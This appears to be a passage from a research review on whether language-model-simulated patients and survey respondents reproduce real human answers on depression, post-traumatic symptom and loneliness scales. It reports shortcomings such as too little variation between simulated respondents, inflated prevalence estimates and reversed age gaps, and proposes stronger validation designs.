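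In a 2026 workshop study summarised in *The Average Patient*, Qian Shen and Yu Han gave severity personas to four open-weight models and tested for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people from two groups have the same total score but tend to answer a particular question differently. Suppose real and simulated patients both score 15, but the simulated ones consistently score a point higher on feeling like a failure and a point lower on sleep. The same total then reflects a different mix of problems in each group. Shen and Han found such differences on most PHQ-9 questions. The models' answers were also highly consistent with one another, so they would have passed the usual reliability check, Cronbach's alpha, which measures that consistency.

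The same test can show whether a question is unfair to one sex. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* applies it to the CES-D, another depression scale, with personas played by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude. Simulated men and women with the same overall level of depression answered some questions differently, but the patterns didn't match those in human data. A questionnaire designer who relied on the simulated answers could therefore rewrite a fair question and keep an unfair one.

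Simulated answers can also exaggerate the correlations between whole questionnaires. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models the answers of 272 real people to one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the human pattern of correlations, but the correlations were stronger than in the human data, even after the researchers allowed for the error in people's answers.

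### People who fake an illness

Psychologists who study malingering ask healthy people to fake a disorder, which provides a human comparison for models imitating patients. *The Average Patient* uses one such experiment, in which 154 university students answered 20 questions about post-traumatic symptoms. Of the students, 69 had suffered a physical or psychological injury, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. The other 39 were also uninjured, but the experimenters told them that an injury would earn them a tuition discount and that no one would ever find out.

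At equal totals, students who were faking answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as students with genuine injuries (the interval includes 1), and honest uninjured students did so 0.99 times as often. The 17 models, which played a student with a genuine injury and were told to answer honestly, each gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as the students who really had one.

When told to fake, 15 of the 17 models raised both their totals and their use of the most extreme answer, whereas students who were faking did not report higher totals than the genuinely injured. A classifier could distinguish 16 of the models from the injured students but could not detect the students who were faking. This last comparison is weak because it used only 14 to 24 genuine patients for each model.

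People who fake an illness may do better than a model given a one-line persona because they can draw on their own experience. A student inventing an injury, for example, may answer several questions from their real sleep pattern, worries and appetite, none of which the persona describes.

### The information budget

Simulated patients can differ from one another only because their personas differ in some way that affects the answers, or because the model's answers to the same persona vary at random. *The Average Patient* uses this to set an upper limit on how much simulated patients can vary, which it calls an information budget.

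The information in a persona can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so two bits are enough to identify one of four severities. A persona that specifies only a severity therefore contains at most two bits, however many patients the researcher generates.

Random variation in the models' PHQ-9 answers is small. Each answer would contribute two bits of entropy if all four options were equally likely, but the models' answers contributed 0.29 to 0.73 bits on average. Nine answers at 0.29 bits total 2.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 6 (2^2.6) equally likely answer sheets. At 0.73 bits, the equivalent is just under 100 sheets. The same calculation gives 1,300 to 12,500 sheets for real people with the same total scores.

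Giving a model more information about each respondent does not help if the model fails to use it. The researchers also simulated 400 fictional clients from CACTUS, a published collection of counselling intake forms. Telling 400 clients apart takes only 8.6 bits, and the forms describe each client's problems, history and relationships, so every client could have had a different answer sheet. Only 43% to 68% of the sheets were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for the same number of real people.

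The researchers then tried adding different things to the persona. The table gives the median variation for seven models as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same totals.

| Persona | Variation |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| With a reminder that people with the same severity differ | 29% |
| With an invented name, job and source of stress | 23% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
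| With five real people's answer sheets as examples | 48% |
| CACTUS clients | 39% |

Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. None of the 52 combinations of model and settings that the researchers tested got above 57%. The models were not the strongest available in late 2026, but even a stronger model cannot determine a patient's appetite from a persona that does not mention it.

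Giving the model the symptoms themselves helped most. The researchers gave five models real answer sheets from NHANES as private background for an interview. An interviewer asked one fixed question about each of the nine symptoms, and a second model rated the transcript on the PHQ-9. The ratings followed the real answers fairly closely, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.83. Two patients with the same total differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for patients given only a severity level. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the real answer sheets.

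Five graduate students read 64 of the transcripts and rated the symptoms. When a symptom had bothered the real person on "several days", the students rated it higher 75% of the time, so the simulated patients' wording was making mild symptoms sound worse.

The repair also limits the model to putting a real person's answers into words, instead of determining who has which symptoms. This is useful for training counsellors but provides no new information about anyone's depression.

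### Estimating how common depression is

Keough tested the population reading by having GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 answer the PHQ-8 for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times per combination in each of two formats, a clinician's notes and a first-person description, for a total of 28,800 responses. The prompt did not mention depression but told the models to answer according to how likely symptoms were for such a person.

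Individually, the simulated people were convincing. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression only if a person has low mood or has lost interest in things. Of the simulated people with high scores, 2.7% had neither symptom, compared with the 10.4% expected from random answers.

As a whole, the simulated respondents did not resemble the US population. Their average depression scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with NHANES, where the average adult scores about 3.

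| PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more | 0.6% | 0% |

These figures leave out transgender personas, for whom no national benchmark exists. Among 14,400 simulated people, one would expect about 86 to score 20 or more, but none did. A health service that planned from this simulation would prepare for more than twice as many patients as it should and for no severe cases.

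The typical American adult scores 0, but the most common simulated score was 8, so the inflation cannot be explained by the models giving everyone the typical answer. The models may instead have been describing the typical person who fills in such a form at a clinic. Keough tested this by comparing the simulated scores with published scores from primary-care patients, and roughly half of the excess remained.

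Under-reporting by real people cannot explain the whole excess either. The simulated average was about 4 points above the human one, so people would have to be hiding more than half of their true score. Compared with the 2021–2023 survey, which people answered in private, the excess shrank by about a point in each group but did not disappear in any.

Differences between groups were also wrong. Black adults in NHANES score 0.33 points higher than White adults, but simulated Black adults scored 0.13 points lower than simulated White adults, a difference not reliably different from zero. The gap between low and high incomes was 4.75 points in the simulation and 2.02 in NHANES. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct either gap. Which symptoms occurred together also varied from group to group, and adjusting the total scores cannot fix that.

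When a model answered twice for the same persona, its two scores fell into different severity bands about a third of the time, and more than half of those changes crossed the threshold of 10. Setting the temperature to 0 nearly eliminated this instability for GPT-4o-mini but made no detectable difference for GLM-4.7.

Two design choices may have made the results worse. Keough used inexpensive models, because a large simulation would probably use them, and gave them only the names of the questionnaires, not the questions. All four models could list the PHQ-8's topics in the right order when asked, but seeing the actual wording might have changed some answers.

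### Loneliness and age

Loneliness is another state that researchers infer from several answers, and the models' errors in simulating it follow a stereotype. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* uses a 2022 European survey in which people said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Their answers add up to a score from 3 to 9. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults under 35 scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those aged 65 or over.

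Mistral Small 4 portrayed the older group as lonelier than the younger group in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland, regardless of how the researchers phrased the introduction. Both models greatly overestimated loneliness in old age. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the age gap right in every country but underestimated loneliness in both groups. In France and Italy it underestimated both by about the same amount, so its estimate of the gap was nearly correct.

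For GPT-5.6 Terra in France, reversing the order of the options changed the gap between age groups from 0.50 points in the wrong direction to 1.67 points in the right one. There were only six answers per age group in each order, so chance may account for some of the change. In the main experiment, which had 50 answers per group, the French gap also varied with the wording of the introduction, from 0.82 points in the right direction to 0.50 in the wrong one.

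GPT-5.6 Terra did much better when asked to estimate the distribution of scores within a whole age group than when asked to play a person. It estimated the French gap at 0.95 points, compared with 1.00 in the survey and 0.23 in the simulation. The model apparently had better information about older people's loneliness than its simulated answers reflected. The survey took place before the models were built, so its results may have been in their training data, but the simulated respondents had the same advantage.

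### Why clinicians approve of simulated patients

Clinicians often rate simulated patients highly. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) worked with three clinical psychologists to build 12 personas with Beck depression scores from 5 to 40. Each persona has up to four main symptoms, a life history and a way of speaking. Two other psychologists talked with all 12 and rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms.

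Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, turned psychiatric case records into detailed profiles, including which facts a patient would volunteer and which they would hold back. Two experts interviewed simulated patients for 30 cases and rated the detailed profiles 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.83 when the model had only the raw record. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 cases with the detailed profiles and 24 with the raw records. The researchers say these results do not show that the simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

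These ratings are good evidence that a transcript reads like a conversation with a patient. But a clinician who rates one patient at a time cannot detect the faults that *The Average Patient* and Keough found, because the lack of variety shows only across patients. About half of real people with high totals report all eight symptoms, so one simulated patient who does so is not suspicious. Ten real people with high totals would all do so only about one time in a thousand.

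*The Average Patient* reports that the TalkDep personas' answers to the PHQ-9 were 1.6 to 4.8 times less varied than real people's. Interview ratings still put the personas in nearly the right order of severity, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the Beck scores in their descriptions. Trainers can use the personas with some confidence as mild and severe practice cases, but not to test whether trainees notice missing symptoms.

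Tests of automated screening tools have the same problem. The researchers tested an AI interviewer on patients with real symptom profiles, in which 18.8% of the first eight symptoms were absent. It classified 96% to 98% of the symptoms correctly, while a useless tool that marked every symptom as present would have scored 81%. Patients defined only by a severity level had almost no absent symptoms, so testing on them could not distinguish the AI interviewer from the useless tool.

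Professional judgement is more informative when it compares whole conversations over time. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients from seven models with people in depression-related conversations. More than 40% of the people were still stuck on their problems after 16 turns. The simulated patients began to move on around the third turn and soon sounded positive, which could lead trainees to expect therapy to work within minutes. They also talked at greater length and varied less. The benchmark's ranking of simulators agreed closely with the preferences of 20 mental health professionals. However, its human conversations came from paid volunteers and actors, because real therapy sessions are confidential.

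### What would count as measuring the state

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that reliability is meaningless without validity, so a stable depression score from a simulated respondent is not enough evidence on its own. The other evidence needed depends on what the researcher claims.

If the claim is about the persona's state, the answers should show symptoms that the persona's description implies but does not list. A good test would describe causes that should affect only some answers. Parents of a newborn who are otherwise happy should report bad sleep and tiredness but answer "not at all" to feeling like a failure. Someone grieving should report low mood before slowness. If all nine answers rise together whatever the cause, the model is responding to how bad the story sounds.

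A similar check is to change one fact about a persona at a time, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did with their simulated employees. Changing role or education moved the answers in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, but changing gender produced a small difference that the real employees did not show. Nobody has yet run this check for depression against a clinical benchmark.

A claim about a real person needs data from that person. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) turns the posts of Italian Reddit users who described depression or anxiety into personas, which then fill in the PHQ-9. The researchers examined how stable the scores were across repeated runs and how closely they matched human judgement. The personas are at least based on what real people wrote, but agreement with human judges does not establish that the scores reflect the users'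 actual condition. If a user's posts never mention trouble sleeping, for example, a model and a human judge who read only those posts can agree on the wrong score.

A stronger design would collect interviews or diaries that do not mention the PHQ-9, build a persona from each, and compare its answers with a later clinical interview of the same person. People under-report on questionnaires, so a simulation that matched their questionnaire answers would reproduce what they were willing to admit. A simulation would add information if it matched the diagnosis better than those answers did. The persona would also have to be more accurate than a simple statistical forecast from the person's age, income and health, or the language model would be unnecessary.

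To estimate the rate of depression in a population, the simulation would have to match a new survey on the average score, the shares above 10 and above 20, and the gaps between groups, with the answer options in both orders. Researchers should also compare it with asking the model directly for the percentages, a method that worked better for loneliness in most of the comparisons.
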